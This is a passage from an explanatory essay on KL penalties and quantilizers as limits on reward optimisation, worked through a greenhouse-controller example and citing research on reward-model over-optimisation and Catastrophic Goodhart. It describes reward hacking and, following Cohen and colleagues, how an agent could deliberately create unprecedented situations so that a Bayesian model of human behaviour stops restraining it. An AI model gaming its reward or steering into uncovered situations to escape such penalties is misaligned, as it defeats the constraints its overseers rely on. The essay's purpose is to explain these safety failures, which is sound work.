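The quantilizer uses the reward only to rank plans, so its figures would stay the same even if the lock kept the greenhouse in range for a million steps. Under the penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh any base probability above zero, however low. Choosing β therefore requires some idea of how large the reward could get, including by mistake.

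### Over-optimisation

Such mistakes are the usual reason for the penalty. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of these mistakes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models learned to predict its scores. When they optimised language models against the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell as the language models moved away from their starting point. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early and didn't improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting point.

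The penalty can fail even when the model stays close to its base, because it limits only an average. Suppose one in a million of the grower's plans would trigger a fault that credits the controller with a billion steps in range. Choosing such a plan 1% of the time adds ten million to the expected reward, but the divergence from the base is only about 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose one at most once in 100,000 times. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if extreme errors in the reward are common enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base and being no more useful than it. The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have errors of this kind.

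Staying close to human behaviour also limits how far a system can surpass it, so developers have a reason to loosen the penalty. *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way to train language models to solve mathematical problems, omits the penalty because the model is meant to move far from its starting point. Over-optimisation is less of a worry in mathematics because a program can check the final answer, but most of what people want from a general assistant is harder to check.

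### When the base model is a guess

Beck's record, the quantilizer and the penalty all need a description of how people act. For complicated behaviour, this description has to be a model that predicts what people would do, and its predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, 2024) examines the consequences of this unreliability.

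In the greenhouse version, the real grower locks the door in one step out of a thousand, independently each time. If the controller knew these probabilities, keeping the door locked would add 6.9 nats to its divergence at every step, or 691 nats over 100 steps. But suppose the controller has only a Bayesian model of the grower, and something unprecedented happens, such as a new pest. The model gives a probability of 0.999 to the grower's usual habits and 0.001 to the hypothesis that a grower would respond to this pest by keeping the door locked.

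The first locked step then adds 6.2 nats to the penalty. Because the model uses the controller's own action as evidence about the grower, the two hypotheses are now about equally probable, and the second locked step adds only 0.7 nats. By the third step, the modelled probability that a grower would keep the door locked is almost 1, so further locked steps add practically nothing. The total penalty never exceeds 6.9 nats, however long the door stays locked. If the lock is worth more than that to the controller, the penalty won't prevent it.

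Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent could exploit this deliberately. A Bayesian model can't rule out simple patterns of behaviour in situations it has no data about, and an agent may be able to create such a situation with a few ordinary actions. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found some evidence that the problem matters in practice, though they considered the systems of the time too weak to show the full failure. Their result makes Byrnes's point about inventions more worrying, because an agent under such a penalty may have a reason to seek out situations the data doesn't cover.

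"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" suggests replacing the rule in its title with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would take an action only as often as every plausible model of the person allows, and would ask the person for help the rest of the time. With the pest in the greenhouse, the usual model of the grower still allows a locked door only once in a thousand steps, so the controller would almost always have to leave it open. But the models would also disagree about many other actions, so the controller would keep having to ask the grower, who has never seen the pest either.
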